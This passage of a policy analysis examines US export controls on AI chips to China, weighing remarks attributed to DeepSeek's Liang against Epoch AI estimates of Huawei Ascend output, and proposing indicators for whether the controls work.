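In the unconfirmed transcript of May 2026, Liang supports Huang's argument more directly than any American analyst does. He said it would be hard to replace Nvidia's cards with Chinese ones if DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's under normal business conditions. Because it can't, "everyone is forced to use domestic chips", in Wu's translation. He thought Nvidia's software advantage was collapsing, partly because AI could now write much of the code needed to move a program to another chip. He expected the software for Chinese chips to be proven within a year.

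Liang also said that Nvidia was "digging its own grave". The remark is odd, because Nvidia had lobbied to keep selling. He may have been treating Nvidia and the US government as one side, or he may have meant Nvidia's prices, since he went on to say that Huawei's large systems built from 950 chips could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in performance and price.

The claim about price is doubtful given his own estimate that four Huawei cards do the work of one Nvidia card. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the chip in the GB300, so four 950DTs would cost $80,000, twice the price of the B300. At those prices, Huawei matches Nvidia on cost only for a buyer who has to pay double for a smuggled B300. The export controls would then be what makes Huawei competitive, which is Huang's point. The four-to-one ratio seems fair, but the true ratio depends on the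 work, because by Epoch AI's figures a B300 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as a 950DT but reads memory only twice as fast.

But Liang also said that Huawei couldn't make enough. He told the investors that Chinese hardware and software had no problem and that "the only problem is insufficient production capacity". He thought China might remain short of capacity "this year, next year, and the year after", which means through 2028, though probably not in five years' time. DeepSeek's latest figures fit this. Chi and Xu report that at off-peak prices one Ascend card brings in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour. A $20,000 card that earned this continuously would cover its purchase price in seven weeks, before electricity and other costs. Even if cards were busy only a quarter of the time, a company would buy as many as Huawei would sell it.

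Liang's statements therefore support both sides without contradicting each other. Because labs can't buy enough Nvidia chips, they train smaller models now and put engineers to work on Huawei's chips. Each fault those engineers fix makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Epoch AI calls this a possible "flywheel", in which demanding users improve the software and better software attracts more users. The shortage may end when Huawei can make more chips or when the US government relaxes its controls. Either way, the improved software would remain, and Nvidia would face a stronger competitor.

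How these compare in size is the real disagreement, and a rough calculation helps. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned 13% of its revenue in China. Suppose that without any controls China would get 13% of the compute Nvidia makes. The table sets this against Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output, in H100 equivalents, with only Chinese HBM available in 2028:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
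|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output | 23 million | Nearly 100 million |
| 13% of Nvidia's output | 3 million | Nearly 13 million |
| Huawei's output | 0.88 million | About 1 million |

Other Chinese chipmakers might add another 50% to Huawei's total. Even so, the compute China forgoes would be more than twice what its own industry makes in 2026 and more than eight times what it makes in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI thinks Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That is about as much as China could have imported in 2028. So Liang could be right that the shortage will have eased in five years, but China could still be well behind.

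The Chinese leaders' remarks about chips can't show whether export controls are worthwhile, which depends on how quickly AI develops. If Amodei is right that the decisive period is 2026 and 2027, the controls are worthwhile even if Huawei is strong in 2031 as a result. If AI develops more gradually, the US may be giving up a huge market, and its leverage over Chinese labs, for a few years' delay.

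### What would decide it

Huawei's production in 2027 will be an early test of whether the controls work, because its stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by then. If output falls or stalls, the controls on memory and tools are working as their supporters describe. If output doubles, after nearly doubling in 2026 contrary to SemiAnalysis's forecast, Huawei will have found another way around the controls, and their long-run downside will come sooner.

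Sales of Huawei's Ascend chips in China, where buyers can't freely import Nvidia's, reveal less than the choices of buyers who can have either. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after the failed R2 run suggests that Chinese labs use Ascend because they must, and Epoch AI says they still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Sales outside China would show whether that is changing. If data centres in countries that can freely import Nvidia's chips start buying Ascends in large numbers, Huang's warning will have come true.

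Supporters of the controls care most about the size of the American lead, but it is also the hardest measure to interpret. If the gap widens in 2027, the cause could be the rule on renting chips abroad, better defences against distillation, or American labs using their own AI to speed up research. Comparing Chinese labs with each other would make it easier to isolate the effect of chips. If the labs that depended most on overseas machines fall behind those with large stocks of chips at home, while both lose access to American models at the same time, chips are the more likely explanation.

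Beijing could provide the best test by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong. If the labs that received them soon trained much larger models, that would confirm that a shortage of chips had been holding them back, and that their own government had contributed to the shortage for most of 2026.
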